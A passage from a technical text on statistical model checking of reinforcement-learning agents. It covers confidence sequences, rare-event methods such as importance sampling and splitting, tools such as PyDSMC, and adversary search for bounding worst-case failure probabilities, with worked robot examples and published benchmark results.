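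An interval can stay valid under repeated looks if the tester divides δ among them. If look number j uses the error allowance δ/(j(j+1)), the allowances sum to at most δ, so all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1−δ. Statisticians call such a sequence of intervals a confidence sequence. The tester can then stop at any look, for any reason, but the intervals are wider. With Hoeffding's inequality and a look after every run, the half-width after 26,492 runs is 0.022 instead of 0.01, and reaching 0.01 takes about 145,000 runs. Looking only after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 runs and so on takes fewer runs, reaching 0.01 by the look at 64,000.

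Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step alternative. The tester allocates part of δ to a rough interval for p, then calculates how many new runs would suffice for the least favourable value in that interval. *Improvements in Statistical Model Checking* (Parmentier, 2025) generalizes rules that adapt the number of runs to the results and derives one for rare events.

### Independent and fresh runs

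All these formulas assume independent runs. A simulator that reuses a random seed produces the same run twice, and 2,995 copies of one failure-free run provide no more evidence than a single run. Independence also fails if the agent keeps its memory between runs or the adversary keeps learning during the test.

Running simulations in parallel can bias the estimated failure probability. Suppose many machines simulate the robot at once and the tester stops when the first N verdicts have arrived. Runs that end early are then overrepresented, and since the robot's failing runs end early, the estimate comes out too high. For an agent whose runs end early when it reaches its goal, the estimate comes out too low, making the agent look safer than it is. Assigning a fixed number of runs to each machine and waiting for all of them to finish avoids the problem. Parmentier sets out the conditions under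 which parallel simulation avoids this bias.

Runs are fresh if they were not used to choose what is being tested. Suppose a developer saves twenty versions of an agent during training, each with a failure probability of 0.03, and tests each with 100 runs. Each version has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the twenty shows none is 62%. The developer would pick that version and report a failure probability of "at most 0.0295 with 95% confidence", which is false because the true probability is 0.03. Testing the chosen version again with 100 new runs, and reporting only those, reduces the chance of a false report to 4.8%. Runs used to train or select an adversary are also not fresh, and testing many adversaries at once requires its own correction.

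### Deep statistical model checking

Deep statistical model checking (deep SMC), described in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), applies this procedure to neural networks. It uses the network as a black-box oracle that supplies an action whenever the simulated MDP reaches a state with a choice, and SMC estimates the property from the resulting runs. The agent makes all the MDP's choices, and the environment behaves purely at random. The method's developers tried it on a simplified version of Racetrack, a driving task in which a car has to reach a goal quickly without hitting a wall.

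Sampling whole runs can reveal faults that don't show up in the usual accuracy scores for networks. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game of crossing ice that has holes. A network may choose the same move as an expert in every state but one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is nearly perfect, but if most routes pass through that state, most runs fail.

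The original tools for deep SMC required a model of the environment in a formal language such as JANI, but most reinforcement learning environments exist only as program code. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python tool that removes this requirement. The tool works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, a widely used interface with one command to reset the environment and another to advance it by a step. The user defines a property as a function that reads a finished run and returns a number. For a failure event, that function is the monitor. PyDSMC can either simulate until the interval is narrow enough or stop after a given number of runs or a time limit and report the interval's width.

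PyDSMC selects the statistical method based on the kind of property, how the user specifies precision, and a setting that requires a sound method. That setting is off by default because unsound methods are standard practice and need fewer runs. In the experience of Gros and colleagues, Clopper-Pearson takes about twice as many runs as the normal interval at the tool's default precision. A failure guarantee needs a sound method, so anyone who uses PyDSMC for one should switch the setting on.

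Gros and colleagues tested trained agents in eight environments: a grid with moving obstacles (Minigrid), a car that has to climb out of a valley, a simplified traffic simulator, the Atari game Breakout and four simulated robots. These results include all the event probabilities they report:

| Environment | Event | Estimate | Reported 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | reaches the goal | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.49 |
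| Minigrid | collides with an obstacle | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Mountain car | reaches the goal | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.0 |
| Traffic simulator | reaches the goal | 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| Traffic simulator | crashes into a wall | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| Half Cheetah (robot) | ends with a negative score | 0.009 | 0.0049 to 0.0131 |

The estimates show that the Minigrid agent fails to reach its goal about half the time but hardly ever collides. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stands still until time runs out, behaviour that an average score would conceal. Whether this agent is safe depends on whether failure means missing the goal or colliding.

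All the intervals in the table are normal intervals, and two of them have zero width. The Minigrid collision estimate met PyDSMC's precision criterion after 1,000 runs, but with no collisions in 1,000 runs, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval extends up to 0.0037. The Half Cheetah figures correspond to 18 events in 2,000 runs, for which the exact interval is 0.0053 to 0.0142. A failure guarantee would use the upper end, which is about 8% lower in the normal interval than in the exact one.

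Sound methods for scores other than 0 and 1 require the user to enter the score's limits. For the traffic simulator, Gros and colleagues state that the total score lies between −100 and 150, but they report an average of about 209. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the confidence interval for that score has no guarantee. A failure indicator avoids this problem because its limits are 0 and 1 by definition.

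Gros and colleagues also compared training curves, which plot an agent's score while it is still learning, with separate evaluation runs in Racetrack, Half Cheetah and a variant of Minigrid. The training curves mostly lay outside the confidence intervals of the evaluation, though in rare cases the two agreed. During training, the agent tries out random actions, and its policy changes between the runs that the curve averages. The version with the highest training score often fell well short of the best version in the evaluation. These results support separate evaluation, but anyone who then picks the version at the peak of the evaluation curve still needs fresh runs for the final bound.

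None of these environments contains an adversary trained to cause failure. The obstacles in Minigrid move at random, so a bound from these runs holds only for obstacles that move that way. A user can test against a learned adversary by placing the frozen adversary in the environment's code, and the statistical analysis stays the same.

### Rare failures

If failures are very rare, a tester learns little about their probability from a feasible number of runs without a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. To be reasonably confident that the risk per mile is below one in 100 million, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require 300 million miles without an accident. Estimating a small failure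 probability p takes even more runs than bounding it. For a standard error of 10% of p, a tester needs about 100/p runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating a different environment in which failures are common and then correcting for the change. It requires a known probability distribution for the environment's behaviour. The tester draws runs from a second distribution, called the proposal, and gives each failing run a weight:

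weight = probability of the run under the real distribution / probability of the run under the proposal.

The average weight, counting runs that don't fail as zero, estimates the real failure probability. If the proposal makes a certain failure 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts for 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing run that the real distribution can.

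Importance splitting starts new runs from states that are already close to failure, without changing the distribution being sampled. The tester defines stages on the way to failure, such as a shrinking distance to an obstacle. When runs reach a stage, the tester saves their states and starts many new runs from them toward the next stage. This requires generative access, which means being able to start the simulator in any chosen state. The product of the success rates at each stage estimates the failure probability. If there are six stages and runs pass each one a tenth of the time, the failure probability is one in a million. A thousand runs per stage, or 6,000 partial runs in all, give a standard error of roughly a quarter of the failure probability in the ideal case. Plain simulation needs over 18 million runs for the same precision.

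Splitting works badly if some failures bypass the stages. If the tester takes disorientation as the robot's first stage and counts only the failures that follow it, the estimate omits failures in which the bystander crosses in front of a normal robot. Against the coin-tossing bystander, the estimate would converge to 0.093 instead of 0.116. Copies of one stored state also share a history, so the binomial formulas don't apply to them. Testers therefore usually repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the results.

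### A learned failure predictor

Importance sampling needs a good proposal distribution. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues obtained one by training a neural network. In their setting, the tester can choose the initial condition of a run, such as the shape of a racetrack, but not the random events that follow. The network estimates f(x), the probability that the agent fails from initial condition x.

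Failures of the final agent were too rare to train such a network, so Uesato and colleagues used failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, already recorded during training. The network also received the stage of training as an input. The approach assumes that the final agent fails in situations similar to those in which the earlier versions failed.

They proved that the estimate varies least if the tester samples each condition x in proportion to its real probability times √f(x), where f(x) is the probability that the agent fails under x. The square root appears because the outcome is still random after the condition is chosen. Relative to its real probability, a condition under which the agent fails 1% of the time is sampled a tenth as often as one under which it always fails. Weighting by f(x) instead would make that a hundredth. To sample from this proposal distribution, the tester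 draws a condition from the real distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x), so most easy conditions never reach the simulator.

The tests used a simulated racing car, where failure meant hitting a wall, and a simulated humanoid, where failure meant falling. When the task was only to find a failure, the method drew a batch of conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. The table gives medians over five agents for this task. For risk estimation, it gives the number of runs needed to come within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time.

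| Task | Plain simulation | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the risk, driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the risk, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

The humanoid had trained for just under 300,000 runs, and plain simulation would need more than that for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. In another test, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid. Plain simulation found no failure in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36, while the predictor led to a version more than three times as reliable. Each gain depends on knowing the distribution of initial conditions and on new failures resembling old ones.

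Later work extended the idea from initial conditions to whole sequences of disturbances. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to produce the most likely gusts that would push an aircraft off a runway. Their proposal distribution mixed the adversary's gusts with ordinary ones. The test problem could be solved exactly and had a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would have needed more than a trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure.

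The estimate was 19% too low, well within its standard error. But Lipkis and Agogino warn that a poorly trained adversary consistently makes estimates too low and can make the upper confidence limit wrong. They suggest taking the upper limit from plain simulation instead. Ten million simulated runs without a failure give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, which is valid but almost a million times the true value.

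### How reweighting produces a falsely narrow interval

In the robot example, an upper limit can be wrong without any warning in the data. Suppose the bystander is known to choose between crossing and crowding by tossing a fair coin, which makes the true failure probability 0.116. A tester believes crossing is the main danger and uses a proposal in which the bystander crosses 99% of the time. The proposal can still produce every possible run, so the estimate is correct on average. Each crowding move multiplies the run's weight by 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each crossing multiplies it by 0.5/0.99, about 0.505.

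When the tester draws a sample of 1,000 runs, there is a 54% chance that every failure in it comes from crossing alone. A typical sample like this contains about 58 failures and gives an estimate of 0.017, with a normal 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.022. The true value is more than five times the upper end. Most of the real risk comes from crowding the robot twice, but only about 4% of samples contain a failure of that kind. When one occurs, its weight of more than 1,250 pushes the estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The interval misses the true value in more than 90% of all samples. Plain simulation with 1,000 runs would have given about 0.116 ± 0.02.

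The interval is narrow because the tester computes its width from the observed weights, and the large weights are missing. Uesato and colleagues argue that their proposal covers all kinds of failure, since neglecting one would have made the variance of the estimate very large. This argument holds over many repetitions, and they could check it against reference values from 5 million driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. A tester with a single sample and no reference value cannot detect the high variance. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method will often underestimate the risk if the predictor underrates some conditions.

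A sound interval requires a known upper limit on the weights. One way to get it is to draw each run from the real distribution with probability one half and compute all weights for the mixture, so that no weight can exceed 2. In the robot example, about 45 of 1,000 runs would then fail after two or more crowding moves, so the tester would see the main danger. Hoeffding's inequality applies again, but it requires four times as many runs because the values range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. For very rare failures, this safeguard removes most of the savings, because the bound from Hoeffding's inequality does not tighten when most of the weights are small.

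### Two uses of a learned adversary

Lipkis and Agogino use an adversary to estimate an average. A tester who wants a failure guarantee uses one to approach the worst case. The training may be similar in both cases, but the assumptions and the results differ:

| | Reweighting runs | Choosing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the environment | known probabilities of its behaviour | a list of permitted choices |
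| Weights | correct for the adversary's influence | none |
| Quantity estimated | average failure probability under the known behaviour | failure probability under this adversary |
| Robot | 0.116 for the coin-tossing bystander | 0.311 for the worst bystander |
| Effect of poor training | estimates that vary wildly or are usually too low | a correct value that may be far below the worst case |

Mixing up the two uses leads to errors. If a tester has the worst bystander play and counts the failures without weights, the result settles at 0.311, which doesn't measure how often the robot fails when bystanders toss coins. If the tester reweights the same runs to represent coin tossing, the result settles at 0.064 instead of the correct 0.116, because this bystander never crosses on the first move, so the sample contains no failures that begin with a crossing.

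For an adversary that chooses freely, the sample-size formulas and Clopper-Pearson limits apply without weights. A sound lower limit for one permitted adversary is also a sound lower limit for p\*, by the definition of p\*. If the robot fails in 300 of 1,000 runs against a bystander who always crowds, the tester can reject, with more than 99% confidence, a claim that the failure probability is at most 0.25 for all bystanders. The upper limit applies only to the bystander tested.

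## Training an adversary to find the worst case

Simulated runs provide little evidence about the worst case unless the adversary in the simulator comes close to causing it. Testers cannot try every adversary, because the number grows exponentially with the number of situations in which an adversary has to choose. To search for a harmful one, they can either improve a single adversary round by round through reinforcement learning or draw many at random and keep the most harmful.

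### Learning from failing runs

Henriques and colleagues improve a single adversary. Their algorithm has these steps:

1. Start with an adversary that picks every available choice with equal probability.
2. Simulate a batch of runs against it, stopping each run when the monitor reaches a verdict.
3. Give each pair of a state and a choice a score, which is the share of the runs through that pair that ended in failure.
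4. In each state, shift probability towards the choice with the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Make the adversary deterministic, so that it always takes its most probable choice.
7. Use SMC to test whether the failure probability under this adversary exceeds the claimed bound.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards single actions, but here only a complete run can count as a failure. The algorithm therefore credits every choice in a failing run, including choices that contributed nothing to the failure. Those choices also occur in many harmless runs, which keeps their scores low.

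For the robot, the first batch runs against a bystander who tosses a fair coin. With 2,000 runs, the average counts are:

| State and choice | Runs through the pair | Of these, failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, cross | 1,510 | 101 | 0.067 |
| N, crowd | 1,730 | 198 | 0.114 |
| D, cross | 435 | 11 | 0.026 |
| D, crowd | 435 | 176 | 0.403 |

Crowding has the higher score in both states. Step 4 computes the new probability of a choice a in state s as

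h · (old probability) + (1−h) · [(1−r) · B(a) + r · score(a) / sum of the scores in s],

where B(a) is 1 for the choice with the highest score and 0 for the others. The number h determines how much of the old adversary survives, and r determines how much probability the algorithm spreads over all the choices in proportion to their scores. With h = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the new bystander crowds with probability 0.71 in N and 0.74 in D, and the failure probability rises from 0.116 to 0.190. No choice ever drops to probability zero, so later rounds can still correct a mistake.

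An adversary that keeps exploring inferior choices causes fewer failures than it could. Step 6 corrects this, and Henriques and colleagues report that it makes a significant difference in practice. For the robot, it produces the bystander who always crowds, with a failure probability of 0.300, the highest a memoryless adversary can achieve. If the state also includes the number of steps left, the scores from the first batch favour crossing in N at the last step and crowding everywhere else. Step 6 then produces the worst possible bystander, with a failure probability of 0.311.

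Henriques and colleagues argue that no round makes the adversary worse. Legay and colleagues object that the rounds do not in general converge to the true optimum. The robot example also shows a gap in Henriques and colleagues' argument, which treats a state's value as the average of its choices' scores, weighted by the adversary's probabilities. In N, this average is 0.091, but the failure probability is 0.116. These differ because one run can visit N several times and make both choices there. They agree if the state includes the number of steps left, since a run then visits each state at most once.

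### Results on large models

For most of their benchmarks, Henriques and colleagues used h = 0.5 and 30 rounds of 2,000 runs, or 60,000 runs per search. Harder problems took up to 5,000 runs per round and 250 rounds. They repeated each search five to ten times from the beginning, arguing that a counterexample is less likely to exist if repeated searches fail to find one.

One series of tests used a mutual-exclusion protocol, which should prevent two processes from using a shared resource at once. One process has a bug that occasionally lets it use the resource when it should wait, and the adversary tries to make a violation as likely as possible. Exact methods give a maximum probability of 0.988 for every system size.

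| Processes | States (approx.) | Failure probability found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁴ | 0.9825 | 98 s |
| 20 | 10⁷ | 0.9850 | 325 s |
| 30 | 10¹⁰ | 0.9859 | 497 s |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 0.9850 | 1,072 s |
| 100 | 10³¹ | 0.9869 | 6,724 s |

The number of states grows by a factor of 10²⁷ from the first row to the last, while the time grows by a factor of about 70. The search scales this well because only a few of the choices affect whether a violation occurs, and the runs reach those choices repeatedly.

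Henriques and colleagues also compared their method with PRISM, which calculates the maximum probability of an event numerically over all states. Their search instead tries to refute claims that the probability stays below some threshold, so a good search refutes the claim for every threshold up to just below the exact maximum. The comparison used models of two network protocols: CSMA, which detects collisions between stations that share a cable, and WLAN, a wireless standard.

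| Model | Exact maximum | PRISM's time | Highest threshold always refuted | Next threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSMA, 3 stations, backoff 4 | 0.86 | 136 s | 0.85 (36 s) | 0.90 (116 s) |
| CSMA, 3 stations, backoff 6 | 0.48 | 2,995 s | 0.45 (19 s) | 0.50 (134 s) |
| CSMA, 4 stations, backoff 4 | 0.93 | 16,244 s | 0.90 (69 s) | 0.95 (233 s) |
| CSMA, 4 stations, backoff 6 | none (timeout) | – | 0.90 (26 s) | 0.95 (259 s), sometimes refuted |
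| WLAN, backoff 5 | 0.18 | 1.6 s | 0.15 (11 s) | 0.20 (125 s) |

In each model with a known maximum, the search refuted every false claim tested, including one only 0.01 below the exact value. It was slower than PRISM on WLAN, whose many symmetries let PRISM store the model compactly, but far faster on the larger CSMA models. The method depends on a few choices being crucial, as they are in these benchmarks, and it did badly on randomly generated models without such structure.

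### An adversary in a single number

The learning algorithm stores a probability for every choice in every state it has visited. An adversary that remembers the whole run would need an entry for every possible history. Legay and colleagues avoid storing any entries by computing each choice when the run reaches it.

An integer identifies the adversary. At each step, the simulator appends the bits of the run so far to those of the integer, and a hash function turns the result into a short, scrambled number. This number seeds a random-number generator, which makes the adversary's choice. The same integer and history always give the same choice, so the integer defines a deterministic adversary with full memory. If the simulator hashes the integer with only the current state, the adversary is memoryless. A separate generator, with a new seed for each run, supplies the chance events.

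The calculation doesn't even have to store the history. Legay and colleagues use the remainder after division by a large prime m, which the simulator can update at each step:

new hash = (old hash · 2^b + code of the new state) mod m,

where b is the number of bits in the code. A toy version for the robot uses b = 2 and m = 101, the codes 1 for N and 2 for D, and the rule "crowd if the hash is odd, cross if it is even". Adversary number 7 begins with the hash 7. Reading the starting state N gives 7 · 4 + 1 = 29, so the bystander crowds. If the robot stays normal, the next hash is 117 mod 101 = 16 and the bystander crosses. If the robot becomes disoriented, the hash is 17 and the bystander crowds. At the last step, the bystander crowds in either case. This bystander causes failure with probability 0.21.

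The toy version also can't produce the worst bystander, who crowds at the second step whatever has happened. That would require the hashes for N and D to both be odd, but after the first step they are neighbouring numbers. Real implementations scramble much better, but a given hash function still can't produce every adversary. 32-bit integers give about 4.3 billion candidates, and most interesting models have many more possible adversaries. D'Argenio and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, since testers can only try a tiny fraction of the integers anyway.

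A simpler design would draw all the adversary's choices from one pseudorandom number generator with a fixed seed, ignoring the state. Legay and colleagues reject it because the adversary would then follow a fixed schedule. Its third choice, for example, would be the same in every run, whatever had happened before.

Drawing adversaries at random works if good ones are common enough. In the robot example, the adversary has two choices in each of six situations that differ in their history, so there are 64 deterministic rules. Four of them reach at least 0.300, and the best reaches 0.311. Fifty random draws have a 96% chance of including at least one of the four, but it takes 293 draws to have a 99% chance of including the best. If success depended on getting 20 two-way choices right, only about one draw in a million would succeed.

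### Why the highest estimate is too high

Choosing the best of many candidates introduces a statistical error. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 adversaries, each of which causes failure with probability 0.1, and gives each one 50 runs. The highest estimated failure probability will be 0.26 or more with probability 63%. If the selected adversary causes 13 failures in its 50 runs, an ordinary 95% lower limit is about 0.16, well above the true value of 0.1.

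Testing more candidates makes the error worse. Every adversary that sometimes causes failure has some chance, however small, of doing so in all 50 of its runs. If the tester keeps drawing such adversaries, one eventually will, and the highest estimate reaches 1. Legay and colleagues point out that this happens whatever the true failure probabilities are, and that the repeated tests in Henriques and colleagues' algorithm have the same problem.

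Their correction makes all the estimates accurate at once. If each of M independent estimates is off by more than ε with probability at most α, they are all within ε with probability at least (1−α)^M. This equals 1−δ when α = 1 − (1−δ)^(1/M), which is roughly δ/M. Substituting α for δ in the formula from Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs per candidate:

N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²), with α = 1 − (1−δ)^(1/M).

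Since α is roughly δ/M, the logarithm is roughly ln(2/δ) + ln M. The number of runs per candidate therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. For ε = δ = 0.01:

| Candidates M | Runs per candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26,492 |
| 10 | 37,982 |
| 100 | 49,493 |
| 1,000 | 61,006 |
| 1,000,000 | 95,545 |

Each tenfold increase in M adds about 11,500 runs per candidate. Every candidate needs its own runs, so the total is still large. For the WLAN model, Legay and colleagues tested 4,000 candidates with 67,937 runs each, or about 270 million runs for every point on their curve. The corrected confidence applies only to the candidates drawn, not to other adversaries.

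### Smart sampling

Most of those 270 million runs tested adversaries that a few hundred runs would have shown to be weak. Smart sampling, developed by D'Argenio and colleagues, uses three stages to shift runs towards promising candidates. Each of the first two stages and each round of the third has a budget of, say, 100,000 runs.

The first stage splits the budget evenly, with 317 candidates and 317 runs each. This gives a rough idea of how high the failure probability can get. The second stage draws new candidates and gives each just enough runs for a fair chance of showing a failure. If the highest estimate so far is 0.01, that means 1,000 candidates with 100 runs each. Any candidate with at least one failure stays. In the third stage, the algorithm tests the remaining candidates, drops the half with the lower failure estimates and divides the same budget among the rest, so the number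 of runs per candidate doubles with each round. It stops when the estimates reach the required confidence.

The reasoning behind the second stage is a short formula. Let g be the share of good adversaries among all those the tester might draw, and q the average failure probability under a good one. With M candidates and N runs each, D'Argenio and colleagues give the chance of seeing a failure caused by a good adversary as

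(1 − (1−g)^M) · (1 − (1−q)^N).

The first factor is the chance of drawing a good adversary, and the second is the chance that at least one run with such an adversary ends in failure. Suppose g = 0.001 and q = 0.01. The first stage's even split gives a 26% chance of both, and the second stage's split raises this to 40% with the same number of runs.

On the WLAN model, smart sampling needed 1.2 million runs per point, less than 1/200 of the earlier number, and its estimates were very close to the true values. It also handled a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, in which six tourists try to agree on a meeting place. For two time limits, it estimated the lowest probability that they meet in time as 0.496 and 0.745, and the correct values were 0.5 and 0.75.

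D'Argenio and colleagues used a version of smart sampling to test thresholds on the same CSMA models that Henriques and colleagues had used. They judge it much faster in general than the learning algorithm of Henriques and colleagues, though they lacked the details for a formal comparison. For three stations and backoff 4, however, smart sampling took 737 seconds on one machine to test the threshold 0.85, while the learning algorithm took 36 seconds on a machine with 32 cores. On a self-stabilizing protocol, where good adversaries are rare, smart sampling missed the true values by more than its stated margin.

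Even the successful results show a small selection error. In a model of a computer virus, the estimated maxima were at most 0.00012 too low but up to 0.0083 too high. All these errors are within the margin of 0.01, but a tester who reports the winning adversary's score from the selection rounds will usually overstate the damage it does.

### Q-learning and the choice of features

*Digging for Decision Trees* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2024) compared a learning algorithm with random sampling on a model of an open-pit mine. A dispatcher sends trucks to shovels and dumps, with random travel and loading times, and the aim is to move as much material as possible in one shift. The search is the same for an adversary, except that the adversary's goal is to maximize the probability of failure instead of the amount of material moved.

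Budde and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and choice and updates an entry after each step. They trained it for 100,000 or 3 million practice runs on seven mines with 4 to 80 trucks. Smart sampling started with 1,000 or 10,000 random candidates.

Smart sampling found dispatchers that moved significantly more material than random dispatching in all seven mines, though not by much. Q-learning did not significantly outperform random dispatching. With 3 million practice runs, it ran out of memory on all the large mines. With the smaller budget of practice runs, there were three cases where the dispatcher it trained to minimize the material moved ended up moving more than the one it trained to maximize it.

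This is evidence against tabular Q-learning on one kind of model. Budde and colleagues suggest that using neural networks or starting the practice runs from different states might work much better. They had no exact maximum for comparison, so we don't know how far the best dispatcher is from the optimum.

The study also compared dispatchers that could use every variable in the model with dispatchers that could use only a few chosen features, such as whether a truck had just been loaded and roughly how busy each site was. With fewer features there are fewer different strategies, so a random draw is more likely to be a good one. The restriction mainly helped in the search for the lowest load. It also made the results easier to read. For the smallest mine, the best dispatcher restricted to features could be written as a decision tree with three nodes, while the one that used all the variables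 needed 269.

An adversary with restricted information is still a permitted adversary, so a tester may use any features that help the search. But the worst adversary may depend on a variable that the tester left out. For failures with a deadline, that variable may be the time left, which can be hard to include. An adversary for the robot can include in its hash the number of steps left, because that number takes only three values. Budde and colleagues left the clock out of their hash because two runs in continuous time almost never reach a choice at exactly the same moment. With the clock included, every choice would get a new hash, and every candidate would behave like random dispatching.

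### Several failures at once

The bystander who makes plain failure most likely barely raises the probability of failure without disorientation. A tester who cares about both events looks for the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no adversary can make one event more likely without making the other less likely.

In later work, D'Argenio and colleagues extended the sampling of adversaries to Pareto fronts. Their methods measure all the properties on the same runs, discard candidates that another candidate beats on every property, and then simulate the rest with new runs. Estimates from the same runs are not independent, so the formula with (1−α)^M does not apply. D'Argenio and colleagues instead divide δ among the estimates, which is valid whether or not the estimates are independent and requires only slightly more runs.

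They tried three splits of the starting budget: 100 candidates with 1,000 runs each, 1,000 with 100 each, and 3,333 with 30 each. Using many candidates with few runs gave the best result for most models under nearly every rule for discarding candidates. Trying many adversaries briefly therefore seems better than examining a few closely, as long as a careful test follows.

The methods usually finished within a minute, even on models that exact tools could not solve in an hour, but the quality of their results varied widely. D'Argenio and colleagues measured quality as the factor by which the front they found must be stretched to cover the true one, so 1 is perfect. The factor was between 1.01 and 1.07 on a small model of a tree with different kinds of fruit, and between 43 and 117 on a large model of a robot carrying breakable bottles. Repeating a search with different random candidates could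 also change the front considerably.

### A sound lower bound and a counterexample

All these searches can end with the same test. The tester freezes the winning adversary, simulates it with fresh runs and computes a lower confidence limit ℓ by a sound method such as Clopper-Pearson. Then

Pr_samples(ℓ ≤ p\*) ≥ 1−δ.

ℓ is a valid lower confidence limit on p\* however the tester found the adversary, because p\* is by definition at least as high as the failure probability under any permitted adversary. A poor search lowers ℓ but doesn't invalidate it. The number of candidates doesn't affect its validity either, because the tester runs the final test on only one of them. If the tester runs the final test on several adversaries and reports the highest limit, δ has to cover all of those tests.

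The result depends on the simulator and on the class of permitted adversaries. If the winning bystander makes a move no real bystander could, the limit is not a bound on p\*.

A developer can also replay the adversary to watch how the agent fails. When an adversary is represented by a single integer, a developer can't tell from the integer how it makes its choices, so Budde and colleagues wrote software that records those choices during simulation and turns them into a decision tree. The tree for one mine contained only six choices.

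If ℓ stays below the claimed bound b, the guarantee p\* ≤ b may be true, or the search may have missed a stronger adversary. D'Argenio and colleagues note that a tester could conclude more if they knew the probability that a random draw produces an optimal adversary, but that finding this probability essentially means solving the original problem.

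## How a weak adversary makes the guarantee false

Suppose a tester has trained an adversary σ, run the agent against it and computed an upper confidence limit u. Write p_σ for the failure probability under this adversary. With confidence 1−δ, the tester knows two things:

p_σ ≤ u and p_σ ≤ p\*.

The runs give p_σ ≤ u, and the definition of p\* gives p_σ ≤ p\*. Both are upper bounds on p_σ, so they don't establish whether p\* is above or below u. To conclude that p\* ≤ u, the tester would also need p\* ≤ p_σ, which means that no permitted adversary causes failure with higher probability than the trained one. Runs against σ provide no evidence for that. A lower limit ℓ on p_σ doesn't need this premise, because ℓ ≤ p_σ and p_σ ≤ p\* together imply ℓ ≤ p\*.

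The claimed bound is false whenever the gap p\* − p_σ is larger than the statistical allowance u − p_σ. More runs shrink the allowance but don't change the gap.

### A short-sighted bystander

Suppose a developer trains the robot's bystander with a reward only for causing failure at the next step. When the robot is normal, crossing causes immediate failure with probability 0.02 and crowding never does, so the bystander learns to cross. It would crowd a disoriented robot, but crossing never disorients the robot, so the bystander always crosses and the robot fails with probability 0.0588.

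In 10,000 runs the tester should expect about 588 failures. The one-sided 99% limit from Hoeffding's inequality is then about 0.0588 + 0.0152 = 0.074, while the worst-case failure probability is 0.311. For the limit to reach 0.311, the sample would have to contain 2,959 failures, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. The bound is therefore false practically every time if it is taken to cover all bystanders, and the tester's reported 99% confidence is correct only for the bystander who always crosses.

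| Runs | Average 99% upper limit | As a bound on the worst case (0.311) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.398 | true |
| 100 | 0.211 | false |
| 10,000 | 0.074 | false |
| 1,000,000 | 0.060 | false |

With 20 runs, the allowance alone is 0.339, so the bound is true by accident.

A bystander who tosses a fair coin at every step causes failure with probability 0.116, and 10,000 runs would give a limit near 0.131, which is also too low, but by less. Training with the wrong reward has produced an adversary about half as harmful as random choices, which is a good reason to include a random adversary in every test as a baseline.

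In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) survey the usual ways of applying SMC to models with open choices, from choosing at random to searching for a good adversary. They write that all of these give only a lower bound on the true maximum, and that how tight the bound is depends heavily on the model.

### "Probably true"

If the trained adversary refutes the claimed bound, Henriques and colleagues' procedure returns "false", and this result is reliable up to the error of the final test. Otherwise the procedure restarts the search from scratch, because one unsuccessful search proves little. After T unsuccessful searches, it returns "probably true".

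The argument for this answer is short. Suppose the claim is false, and each search independently finds an adversary that refutes it with probability at least p. Then all T searches miss with probability at most (1−p)^T. This is no more than η if

T ≥ log η / log(1−p).

With p = 0.3 and η = 0.01, the formula gives 13 searches, and the tester seems to have 99% confidence. The result depends almost entirely on p:

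| Chance p that one search succeeds | Searches needed for 99% | Chance that 13 searches find a refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 459 | 12% |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 1.3% |

The formula is correct, but the procedure doesn't supply p. Henriques and colleagues argue that p is greater than zero, which is not enough to compute T, and they concede that they cannot say how close a candidate is to the optimum at any given point. The tester can't estimate p from the searches either, because all thirteen would fail if the claim were true, and would almost certainly fail if it were false and p were 0.001.

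Their experiments used ten searches for each answer of "probably true". Ten searches give 99% confidence only if p is at least 0.37. On the largest of their CSMA network models, some executions of the whole procedure refuted the threshold 0.95. The claim was therefore false, but other executions failed to refute it after ten searches each. If half of all executions had failed to refute it, p would have been about 0.07, and 99% confidence would have required 67 searches.

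Another of their answers cannot be checked. In the largest motion-planning model, on a 200 × 200 grid, the adversary tries to maximize the probability that two robots complete their task. The procedure refuted the threshold 0.90 and answered "probably true" for 0.95. PRISM ran out of time on this model, and a hand calculation showed only that the maximum should be below 0.966, so it could lie on either side of 0.95.

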